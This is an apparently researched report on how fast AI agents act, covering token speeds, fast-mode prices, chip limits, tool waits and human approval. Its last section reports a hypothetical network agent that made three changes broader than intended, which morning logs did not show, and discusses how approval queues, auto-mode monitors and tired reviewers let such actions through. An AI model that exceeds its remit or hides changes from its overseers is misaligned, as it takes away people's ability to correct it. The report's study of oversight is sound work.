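Software can also get high speeds out of ordinary GPUs. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports that Xiaomi and a partner passed 1,000 tokens a second in June with a trillion-weight model on a standard eight-GPU server. At the end of September, OpenAI added an Ultrafast mode, run on Nvidia GPUs, for GPT-6 Astra, a more expensive model than Sol. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that the mode runs at up to eight times the standard speed and that OpenAI used its own models to improve the software. The top speed in Codex,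 OpenAI's coding agent, is 300 tokens a second, according to IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026). Developers who connect their own programs get up to six times the standard speed.

Another approach is the diffusion language model, which works on all the tokens in a reply at once instead of writing them one after another. It starts with a reply of blanks and predicts all of them in one pass. It keeps some of the predictions, perhaps a tenth, and predicts the rest again with those in place. Ten passes can then produce the whole reply, however many tokens it has. In June 2026 Willison timed Google's DiffusionGemma at 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second. An earlier Google diffusion model reached 857 tokens a second in 2025, though Google compared its quality to that of one of its cheapest models.

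### One decision at different speeds

Suppose an agent needs 214 tokens to weigh a few options and write a command to a tool. That is about 160 words, using the common estimate of three words for every four tokens. The table shows how long the model takes to generate the tokens, and how long the whole decision takes including a half-second wait for the first token.

| Serial speed | Example | Generating 214 tokens | Including the first-token wait |
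|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | Standard service | 4.28 s | 4.78 s |
| 300 tokens/s | GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 0.71 s | 1.21 s |
| 750 tokens/s | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 0.29 s | 0.79 s |
| 3,431 tokens/s | Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 0.06 s | 0.56 s |

People take about 0.23 seconds to press a button when a light comes on, and about 0.35 seconds to choose between two keys. The standard service takes 18 times as long as the button press just to generate its tokens. At 750 tokens a second, generation takes about as long as the button press, and at 3,431 tokens a second it takes roughly a quarter as long.

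But when the wait for the first token is included, even the Groq rack takes more than twice as long as the button press, and the wait accounts for nearly 90% of that time. Going from 750 to 3,431 tokens a second saves less than a quarter of a second. Sending the cache from one kind of machine to another could make the wait even longer.

People do much worse when they have to read an agent's reasoning before it acts, and they are already too slow for ordinary models. At Brysbaert's reading speed of 238 words a minute, the 160 words take about 40 seconds. The standard service writes them more than nine times as fast, Ultrafast about 140 times and the Groq rack about 650 times.

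The software developer Martin Alderson says he can keep up with about 100 tokens a second. This is nearly 20 times Brysbaert's reading rate, so he must be skimming the output, much of which is code. Alderson also notes that models now spend most of their time on reasoning they don't display.

### What customers pay for speed

In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. In November it launched one for Claude Fable 5.2 that offered the same speed-up for only twice the price. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called that "a remarkably good deal" in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI also charges twice the price for a similar speed-up of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its developer guide *Fast mode*.

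| Service | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times | 6 times | $150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | Up to 2.5 times | 2 times | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Up to 6 times (8 in Codex) | 6 times | $300 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 times | $80 |

Part of the premium pays for the smaller batches that speed requires. The prices also include whatever margin the companies can get, so they are only a rough guide to the cost.

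The price of reading matters for agents as well as the price of writing, because the model rereads its context at every step. Suppose GPT-6 Astra reads 10,000 cached tokens and then writes the 214-token decision. At the standard prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the step costs about 2 cents. Ultrafast raises that to about 12 cents, half of it for reading. An agent that takes 1,000 such steps a day would cost about $124 instead of $21. That is expensive for sorting email but worth paying if it prevents an hour-long outage at a large company.

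In February, Anthropic advised using fast mode mainly when someone is waiting. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists live debugging and quick rounds of coding as recommended uses, and reports that Anthropic suggested the standard mode for longer autonomous runs. Agents act with the least supervision during those runs, so the first customers for fast mode were not necessarily the people running the most independent agents.

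### Too few chips for everyone

Customers can't always get more speed by paying more, because there may not be enough chips. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple each year relative to capacity. The estimate is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models processing those tokens are, and smaller models keep getting better.

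Chips generate far fewer tokens a second when the context is long. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, about 3.4 million of them at the end of 2025, could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, a length coding agents often work with, they could generate only 500 million, a fortieth as many. Epoch AI assumed that users would accept 35 tokens a second, so giving every user 750 would require many more chips, or different ones.

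Larger batches get more output from scarce chips, but only up to a limit. In Epoch AI's idealised example, a rack of 72 chips reaches its maximum throughput at about 870 simultaneous users. Beyond that, extra users only slow everyone down. A company short of chips therefore has reason to raise the price of faster service, ration it, or let the service slow down when it's busy.

OpenAI has both limited access to Ultrafast and arranged for more computing capacity. It opened the August version only to selected customers and said it would admit more as capacity grew. Its agreement with Cerebras should supply 750 megawatts in stages through 2028. The September version, which runs on GPUs, was open to developers from the start, so access was much wider within two months.

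OpenAI warns in its guide to Fast mode that it may slow some of a paying customer's requests to standard speed if their traffic rises too quickly. Once traffic reaches a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises raising it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to ten million takes about an hour and a half. OpenAI introduced this rule to manage load, but the rule also makes it harder for one customer to start a huge number of fast agents at once.

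On-chip memory may ease part of the memory shortage. Nellis (2025), in *Nvidia to license Groq technology, hire executives*, notes that chips like Groq's don't need the external high-bandwidth memory that is scarce across the industry. But a large model needs so many of these chips that they could become scarce instead.

### Whether serial speed has a ceiling

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that no law of nature limits AI to the speed of human thought. In the essay's starting example, a 70-billion-weight model on Cerebras hardware finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens a second. Gwern would not be surprised if the same task eventually took 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster.

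Most of Gwern's proposals cut the amount of work instead of speeding up the chip. Programmers could design a language in which a whole program takes a handful of tokens. Developers could train models to reason more tersely, or to reason internally without writing it out. They could also merge several layers into one, so that each token passes through fewer layers, or run ten short attempts in parallel and keep the best. While a person is answering a question, the model could work out its response to each likely answer. Engineers could also build one model's weights permanently into a chip, and cool the chip heavily to run it faster.

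Token speed would have to reach 225,000 tokens a second to supply the whole gain alone. So Gwern's estimate depends on models doing equally good work with far fewer tokens and far less computation per token. Parallel attempts might recover some of the lost quality, but nobody has shown that all these savings can be combined. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need to write complicated programs in milliseconds. The case for extreme speed is stronger in a contest. A robot hand with a fast enough camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors because the camera detects the opponent's move early enough for the hand to counter it.

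Processor clock speeds have risen only slowly since 2002, when Intel sold a 3 gigahertz chip, but clock speed isn't what limits current models. That weakens the sceptics' objection that work which must happen in sequence is hard to speed up.

Communication between chips is a more serious limit. In Erdil's example, a 70-billion-weight model needs 320 exchanges between chips for every token. The Groq rack takes 350 nanoseconds to pass data from one chip to the next. If every exchange took only one hop and everything else took no time, a token would take 112 microseconds, for a maximum of about 8,900 tokens a second. Guessing several tokens ahead could raise that, and a model that fits on one chip avoids the problem. The startup Taalas built a single chip around an 8-billion-weight model from 2024, and it writes 17,000 tokens a second. As Willison notes, such a chip presumably takes a long time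 to produce, and by then there may be a better model.

Larger models are also slower, and customers may prefer them anyway. In an online debate about whether AI would run far above human speed, one participant argued that buyers must choose between quick thinking and good thinking. GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5, yet people chose it for a large share of their work. He argued that a better decision is worth waiting for in work such as running a company. He speculated that models doing the most complex and economically important work would settle within 10 to 100 times human speed, and that some might be slower than people.

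His opponent expected customers to want models much faster than people for many purposes, even if quality sometimes suffered. The opponent's main argument was about a later period, when AI might double the size of the economy every few weeks. Designing and building things at that pace would require thinking much faster than people can. The first participant accepted that speed matters most for some tasks, such as arithmetic, where computers are already far ahead. He also granted that physics might favour either very large models or very fast ones. So they disagreed mostly about how much extra speed helps with the hardest work, and whether buyers' choices today are evidence about an economy changing that quickly.

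Products released in 2026 support Gwern's view of what is technically possible. OpenAI made its best model up to 14 times faster without switching to a smaller one, and Xiaomi and OpenAI both found large gains on ordinary GPUs. Models are also getting terser, as Gwern proposed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens. None of this comes close to a 150-fold gain for a leading model. The speeds above 3,000 tokens a second come from models with 31 billion weights or fewer.

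The evidence on demand is more mixed. Companies can now sell one model at several speeds, so customers can pay more for speed instead of accepting lower quality. Several charge two to six times the normal price for fast modes, which suggests that they expect enough buyers. But customers could spend the same money on more reasoning at the standard speed, and no provider has published how much of its traffic uses the fast modes. Alderson, who chooses models for speed now that many are good enough, had not come across anyone using the expensive fast versions for everyday work. He found anything above 200 tokens a second almost unnerving.

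The guess of 10 to 100 times human speed has been fairly accurate so far. Standard services run at about 10 times human reading speed, GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode at nearly 60 times and GPT-5.6 Sol's at about 140 times. But reading is only a small part of thinking, and these services are only months old.

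## Waiting for tools, and why a faster model helps less than expected

A faster model shortens only part of each step, because the agent still has to wait for its tools. In some kinds of work, those waits take longer than all the model calls together. A model that writes 14 times as fast may then speed up the whole job by less than a factor of two.

### A coding task from start to finish

When a developer asks a cloud-based agent to fix a bug in a large program, the service first has to start an environment, an isolated workspace containing the program and the software it depends on. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, timed 144 runs of coding tasks like this. The average run took 5.8 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and 10.8 minutes with GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model running on a local chip. Starting the environment and the agent took 31% to 48% of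 the time. The files for one environment averaged 3.5 gigabytes, and the computer had to adjust their ownership settings before the agent could use them. The timings exclude downloading the files, so a first run would take longer.

Next the agent looks for the bug. Reading or editing a file took less than half a second. To check a change, the agent runs a command that tests the program. Commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average, and tests made up 73% of all command time with Haiku and 45% with GLM. Installing missing software accounted for about another 10%. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced a coding run in which one installation took 171 times as long as the quickest command, a simple text edit.

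The agent may also need to look something up on the web. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured a median wait of 1.2 seconds for searches and page loads in a web-browsing benchmark, but one call in 20 took 70 seconds or more.

If the tests fail, the agent changes the code and runs them again. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same tests at least three times in a row. These repeats took up 7% of the total time with Haiku and 21% with GLM. The time a task takes is also hard to predict. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent produced a different solution each time.

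The program that runs the agent's loop adds almost no delay. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) studied customer-service agents that waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each model reply, while the agents' own software needed an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds of computing per step.

### How developers' agents spend their time

Benchmark tasks are short and self-contained, but real work often isn't. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, between September 2025 and June 2026. On average, an agent made 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls to complete one request. Half of all requests needed no more than two tool calls, but a few long requests raised the averages.

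In a typical step, the model reread about 119,000 tokens from its cache, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. The median speed, including the wait for the first token, was 46.8 tokens a second in Claude Code and 33.9 in Codex.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 4.3 min | 38.3 s |
| Model time per request | 1.7 min | 28.8 s |
| Tool time per request | 2.5 min | 0.3 s |
| Model time per step | 11.5 s | 4.9 s |
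| Tool time per step | 16.8 s | 0.1 s |

Tools add little time at the median, but on average they take longer than the model because a small number of very slow calls account for most of the tool time. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the tool time. In Claude Code, 70% of calls finished within a second, and together they took less than 1% of the tool time.

A faster model would therefore greatly speed up most requests but have much less effect on the total working time. The agents worked for 2,783 hours altogether, and tools were running for 59.8% of that time. If every model call had been instantaneous, the work would still have taken about 1,660 hours.

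This "tool time" includes more than running software. Claude Code treats handing part of the job to a second agent or asking the user a question as a tool call, and either can take minutes. In Codex, three-quarters of the measured tool time went to a tool that mostly waits for an earlier command to finish. Nearly a fifth of Codex's tool time was overhead around the tools, which can include waiting for the user's permission.

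The developers also used their agents largely for research on computer systems, which probably involves more long builds and experiments than most programming, so the 60% share may be unusually high.

Slow tool calls delay whole tasks but not every action. An agent usually needs only one quick call to delete a file or change a setting, so it can still act within seconds. Slow tools also narrow the agent's lead over people without reversing it, because a programmer who runs the same tests has to wait just as long.

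### Why studies disagree about the model's share

In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the model accounted for 41% of the time agents spent on requests. Zheng and colleagues found a similar share, 40% to 45%. But Yuan, Nayak and colleagues found a share of 71% to 98% across five benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026). Chang and colleagues tested ten applications and found that in five of them, tools and environments took roughly as much time as the model or more. An agent that operated a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time in the desktop environment. One that did machine-learning research spent 90% of its time running experiments.

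Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Zheng and colleagues included the time to start the environment, while Yuan and colleagues counted only model calls and tool calls. Without start-up, tools took 20% of the time in the first study with Haiku and 35% with GLM, leaving 80% and 65% for the model. Yuan and colleagues found that tools took up to 18% of the time on a similar set of software-engineering tasks, which is close to the Haiku result. The match between 41% and 40–45% is a coincidence, because start-up accounts for much of the non-model time in the first study and very slow tool calls account for most of it in the second.

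Yuan and colleagues also counted a second agent's entire run as one tool call. On GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that often require web searches, these calls took 5 to 15 minutes on average, depending on the model. The second agent presumably spent most of that time running its own model, so the share of time spent on tools is probably lower than the study reports. The highest share it reports is 29%, on GAIA.

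The share of time an agent spends waiting for tools depends on the task. Chang and colleagues gave Claude Code six kinds of request, all with the same underlying model. The model took up to 90% of the time on questions about films, business data and databases, while tools took up to 84% on requests that involved maps, wikis or moving data between systems.

A slow model also takes up a larger share of an agent's time. Yuan and colleagues ran models of about 30 billion weights on two H100 chips. In one test, each request received about 30 tokens a second with 15 agents running at once. With 25 agents, the key-value caches no longer fit in memory, and the speed fell to about 10 tokens a second. Chang and colleagues saw a similar effect with their desktop agent. When they raised the batch size from one request to four, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds, and the model replaced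 the desktop as the main source of delay.

Giving the tools more processing power has the opposite effect. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues gave coding agents' environments between 8 and 96 processor cores. With more cores, the code ran faster and a larger share of the remaining delay came from the model.

So no single percentage can describe agents in general. As models get faster, their share of the total time should fall in all of these set-ups unless the tools speed up too.

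### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the share of time that part takes. The rule, now called Amdahl's law, is:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, k is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole task becomes. If the original task took one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f and the faster part now takes f/k, so the new total is (1 − f) + f/k. As k grows, f/k shrinks towards zero, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

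Chang and colleagues tested an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and their results allow a rough check of Amdahl's law. They ran the agent first with models that wrote 21 tokens a second and then with models that wrote 51, 2.43 times as fast. Model calls took 49% of the time in the slower version, so the law predicts a speed-up of 1/(0.51 + 0.49/2.43), or 1.41. The total running time fell from 14.0 hours to 10.0, a speed-up of 1.40. The close match is partly luck, because the model that planned the searches stayed the same and the time spent outside model calls also fell by almost an hour.

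The law also works backwards. If we know how much faster the model became and how much faster the whole task became, we can work out what share of the time the model took:

f = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/k)

Cerebras (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode with the standard service. OpenAI says Ultrafast mode runs at up to 14 times the standard speed, so k is at most 14. On a sample of tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal and financial documents, the whole job went 5.6 times as fast. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, it went 6.9 times as fast.

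For GDPval, f is (1 − 1/5.6)/(1 − 1/14), or about 88%, and for the exam questions it is about 92%. Even an infinitely fast model could therefore speed up the GDPval tasks only about 8.7 times and the exam questions about 12.6 times.

At those shares, a GDPval task that took an hour on the standard service consisted of about 53 minutes of generation and 7 minutes of everything else. Ultrafast cuts generation to just under 4 minutes, so the task takes a little under 11. Everything else then accounts for nearly two-thirds of the time, and doubling the model's speed from there would save less than two minutes.

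These shares are rough estimates. Cerebras sells the hardware and ran the tests itself, and it warns that results vary with the task, the set-up and the date. It compared the two services on tasks that both did equally well, and those tasks may not be typical of customers' work. The calculation also assumes that the agent wrote about as much and used its tools about as often in both versions.

"Up to 14 times" is a maximum, so the average speed-up in these tests may have been smaller. If generation was only ten times as fast, the shares rise to 91% and 95%, and the ceilings rise from 8.7 and 12.6 to about 11 and 20. The original ceilings are therefore closer to minimum estimates.

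The exam figure is less certain than the GDPval one because Cerebras doesn't specify the baseline. An earlier Cerebras post reported an almost exactly sevenfold speed-up on the full exam, but compared Ultrafast with a different company's model, Claude Fable 5. If the 6.9 also came from comparing two different models, we can't use it to work out what share of the time generation took. The GDPval test ran both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with the same reasoning setting, so it is a fairer comparison.

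The table applies the law to the other studies. It assumes that every part of a model call becomes 14 times as fast.

| Work | Model's share of time | Speed-up with a 14 times faster model | Speed-up with an infinitely fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research, Chang and colleagues | About 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Developers' coding requests, Zhu and colleagues | 41% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
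| Coding tasks with start-up, Zheng and colleagues | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 times | 1.7–1.8 times |
| Coding tasks without start-up, Zheng and colleagues | 65–80% | 2.5–3.9 times | 2.9–5.1 times |
| Five benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues | 71–98% | 2.9–11 times | 3.4–50 times |
| GDPval tasks, Cerebras | 88% | 5.6 times | 8.7 times |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because a model call includes the wait for the first token as well as generation. Zhu and colleagues estimated this wait at 3.1 seconds per step in Codex, compared with half a second for a typical chat model. Codex then generated 61.3 tokens a second, so its median output of 184 tokens took about 3 seconds, and the wait made up roughly half of a typical call. At 750 tokens a second, the same output would take a quarter of a second, but if the wait stayed the same, the whole call would be less than twice as fast.

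The customer-service agents had a similar problem. Sreenivasa found that each output token added about 19 milliseconds to a fixed delay of 0.9 to 1.2 seconds per call. A typical reply was only about 100 tokens long, so at least a third of the 2.7-second wait did not depend on generation speed. The fixed delay matters less when the model reasons at length, which may be why the Cerebras results are so much better than these calculations suggest.

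### Tools built for human speed

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects tools to become a serious limit on agents' speed because programmers designed the tools for people. At a conference held by Nvidia, he gave the example of a compiler, the program that turns programmers' code into something a computer can run (Computer Weekly, 2026). Programmers rarely care how long a compiler takes to start, but the delay would matter for an agent that works much faster than a person.

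The figures from Zhu and colleagues show how this could happen. At 50 tokens a second, a model needs 4.3 seconds to write 214 tokens, so a 0.3-second tool call adds little to the total. In the same conversation with Dean, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said he could see relatively large models running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second. At 10,000, writing the 214 tokens would take about 0.02 seconds, and the same tool call would take 14 times as long.

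But people can redesign tools. Dean said that coding tools were already changing and that business software had to follow, so that agents could work on spreadsheets and documents through code. An agent that edits a spreadsheet file directly doesn't have to take a screenshot after each click or wait for windows to open. Simpler interfaces can also save model time. Chang and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent either a compact text description of each page or that description plus the page's code and a screenshot. The fuller version required 4.8 times as many input tokens per step and raised the model's share of the time from 47% to 62%.

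A service can also avoid start-up delays in principle by keeping environments ready, but somebody has to pay for the idle capacity. The platform Sreenivasa studied reserves a separate environment for each conversation. The average conversation lasted 33 seconds, but the platform holds the environment for another 15 minutes unless the customer's software closes it. Running many agents on shared hardware saves money but slows their tools. When Chang and colleagues ran eight coding environments at once, the job took 54 seconds with 16 processor cores reserved for each environment and 66 seconds with all 128 cores shared.

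Caching, which means storing a result and reusing it, removes some waits. In one day's records from a commercial search agent, Chang and colleagues found that 27% of the distinct queries came up more than once, and that these repeated queries made up 67% of all searches. Reusing results cut total search time by 19%. Caching works well for facts that rarely change, but it is risky for those that change often, such as the number of seats left on a flight, and it can't help an agent test code it has just rewritten.

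Agents can also run several tools at once, but they often need one tool's result before they can choose the next action. Bai and colleagues report that only 15% to 25% of tool calls in GAIA and a coding benchmark could run in parallel with the previous call. The developers' agents made 1.2 tool calls per step on average, so they seldom ran several at once.

### Starting a tool before the model asks for it

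SPORK, a system built by Bai and colleagues, tries to shorten the wait for tools by starting them early. A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens before it calls a tool, and the tool normally sits idle until then. Once the model has written its first token, SPORK starts a second copy of the request and forces the copy to write a tool call immediately. If the copy assigns a high enough probability to the tool's name, SPORK runs the call while the original keeps reasoning. When the original writes its own call, SPORK compares the two. If they match exactly, the result may already be available. Otherwise, SPORK discards the early result and runs the original's call as usual.

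The model's choice of tool can be predicted long before its exact request. On GAIA, SPORK's early guess had the right tool 98% of the time but the full details right only 8% of the time. When SPORK guessed 80% of the way through the reasoning, the details were right 61% of the time, and at the end 97.5%. A later guess is more reliable but leaves less time for the tool to run while the model is still reasoning. SPORK therefore guesses repeatedly and acts on the first guess that passes its confidence test.

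On GAIA, this reduced the median time per question by 10%, from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of questions exceed, fell by 18%, from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. On a benchmark whose searches took only 0.9 seconds, the 95th percentile fell by just 6%, because making the guess takes time too.

Tools took 16% to 37% of the time in the benchmarks that Bai and colleagues measured. By Amdahl's law, if SPORK hid every tool wait completely, the most tool-heavy of these tasks would run 1.58 times as fast.

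Running a tool while the model reasons saves less time when the model is faster, because the reasoning ends sooner. Writing 2,000 tokens takes 40 seconds at 50 tokens a second but 2.7 seconds at 750. The average tool call on GAIA took 4.8 seconds, so a model at the higher speed would usually finish reasoning before the result arrived.

SPORK also starts only tools that read information and change nothing. In the cancelled flight example, it could search for other flights early, since an unnecessary search does little harm, but it couldn't buy a ticket on a guess. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents could try some riskier actions in an isolated copy and undo them if the guess was wrong, but nobody can undo a bank transfer or an email that way.

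Another way to save tool time is to make fewer calls. Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but a fast model can spend some of the time it saves on more reasoning before it acts. Yuan and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on data-analysis tasks with and without reasoning. It averaged 18 rounds of tool use per task with reasoning and 109 without, and one task without reasoning took 786. Most of the extra rounds came from trying to edit files, because 95% of the 2,757 edits failed and the model kept retrying. This was an extreme case, and the other model in the study showed a much smaller difference. Still, extra reasoning can save more waiting than it adds when each mistake means another slow test.

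### Waits that engineers can't remove

Bai and colleagues argue that trips across a network, environment start-up and database access won't improve as quickly as models have. Start-up is the easiest to avoid, since an operator can keep an environment running. The delay from distance is harder to avoid, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message from London to Sydney and back takes at least 0.17 seconds. The operator can move the agent closer to the server it uses, but an agent that depends on servers in several countries can't be close to all of them.

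Many tools belong to someone other than the agent's user. A traveller can pay for a faster model, but that won't speed up the airline's booking system. The airline may have little reason to improve a system that already answers people in three seconds, though this could change if most of its customers used agents. Some waits are also deliberate, such as a bank's hold on a large payment or a cooling-off period in a contract.

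Physical processes are the firmest limit. If a laboratory experiment takes three days and an agent needs an hour to plan it, an infinitely fast model would save one hour out of 73. The agent could produce more results per week by planning better experiments or running many at once, but the cells in each dish would grow no faster. Machine-learning experiments took 90% of the research agent's time in Chang and colleagues' tests, but more or better chips can shorten many of them because they consist of computation.

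## Human approval, errors and usage limits

In the cancelled flight example, the agent spent 10 of the job's nearly 11 minutes waiting for the traveller to approve a $60 charge. A faster model or tool would not have shortened that wait. People impose such delays because they want a say in what agents do and because agents make mistakes. Companies also set limits to control costs and keep out unwanted software.

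### How supervision limits the action rate

An agent that needs approval before each action can act no faster than its reviewer decides, and adding more agents doesn't raise that limit.

A supervisor can instead let the agent run, watch it, and interrupt when something looks wrong, but everything the agent does before she reacts takes effect. If it acts every five seconds and she takes two minutes to spot a problem, it takes 24 actions in that time, and an agent ten times as fast takes 240. If the owner can tolerate at most ten wrong actions, the agent can act only once every 12 seconds, unless something quicker than a person can stop it, as automatic halts stop trading on stock exchanges.

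When people review an agent's work afterwards, the agent can act at full speed, and review limits only how quickly people can use the results. A programmer who needs half an hour to review a change can accept 16 in an eight-hour day, even if agents wrote 200 overnight. This works for code that customers don't receive until someone has reviewed it. On a live system, review comes too late to prevent harm and may not reveal it. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a column by an executive at a networking company, describes a hypothetical agent that repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. The logs that someone reads in the morning show that the fault is gone, but not that the agent also made three other changes, all broader than intended.

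### Ten agents and one reviewer

Suppose ten agents each ask for a decision every two minutes, and one person needs 30 seconds per decision. The agents send five requests a minute, and she can answer two. If the agents keep doing other work while they wait, after an hour she will have answered 120 requests and have 180 left.

An agent often can't continue until the reviewer answers its request, so the queue stops growing once most of the agents are waiting in it. The reviewer then answers two requests a minute without a break and reaches each agent every five minutes. Each agent works for two of those minutes and waits for three.

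A faster model wouldn't help. If each agent needed one minute of work between decisions instead of two, it would wait for four minutes out of every five, and the ten agents would still get a total of two decisions a minute.

The fan-out ratio implies that the approver could keep up with four agents, but only if their requests arrived evenly spaced. If a large group of agents sends a combined 1.5 requests a minute at random times, she is idle a quarter of the time, yet the average request waits 45 seconds before she starts on it.

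One way to reduce the agents' waiting time is to send the reviewer fewer requests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a filter that an engineer built at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and passed sensitive ones to a person. With such a filter, the ten agents would need a decision from her only once every two minutes. The agents would also hardly wait if she approved requests without reading them, since at two seconds a click she could answer 30 a minute.

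### How long agents run unattended

In early 2026, Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The longest one in a thousand of these turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat as new users arrived. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition explain part of it. Running time is an imperfect measure of independence, though, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

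New users let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving actions to watching for trouble, though experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

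The agent also caused delays by stopping for user input. It offered the user a choice between approaches in about a third of its stops and asked for approval in another 11%.

The same study examined about a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

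Agents waited for people much less in later data. In August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company stopped asking most individual and team subscribers to approve each action by default. A second model now checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions as a result. The Nuro engineer once ran an agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it produced three proposed code changes. This is a single success story from a vendor's article, but the seven-hour run was far longer than the longest runs in January.

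Some people also supervise several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that more than 10% of Codex users managed at least three simultaneously at some point each week. Vaughan (2026) reports that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile accumulated 71 hours of agent running time a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

Such agents can write more than people have time to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each human prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At the reading speed Brysbaert reported, 2,400 words take about ten minutes to read.

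### What repeated approval does to attention

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate is not by itself evidence that users are inattentive. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers' own files were not at risk, so people may be more careful on real projects, but that doesn't explain why the refusal rate fell as the session went on.

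People examine bigger decisions more closely. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than errors in the plan. Reviewing plans also takes less time. If one two-minute decision on a plan replaces 20 decisions of 30 seconds each, the reviewer saves eight minutes.

According to *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, an article on the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, the AI ethics researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that a reviewer has to reconstruct work she didn't do, and that people under pressure take fluent writing as a sign of correctness. They propose that people state their reasons before approving anything important. If that added 30 seconds to every decision in the queue example, the ten agents would get one decision a minute instead of two.

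Code review has the same problem on a larger scale. News Anyway's *AI Coding Addiction Drives Developer Burnout, Survey Finds* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for code that arrives faster than developers can check that it is correct and secure. It cites a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 66% of developers said they were spending more time fixing AI code that was almost right. Today's models are much better, but they also write much more code. *The Human Is the New Bottleneck* cites research in which drone operators stopped noticing problems when they supervised too many aircraft. To cope, the essay's writer lets several agents finish and then reviews their work together, which avoids switching back and forth.

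### Why errors cost time

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, and an error in one step doesn't affect the others, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

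So the agent has to check its work and redo what failed. Suppose a check takes as long as one step and catches every error, after which the agent repeats everything since the last check. If it checks every k steps, a 100-step task takes on average

(100/k) × (k + 1) / 0.99^k

step-lengths of time.

| When the agent checks | Average time, in steps |
|---|---|
| After every step | 202 |
| Every 10 steps | 122 |
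| Every 25 steps | 134 |
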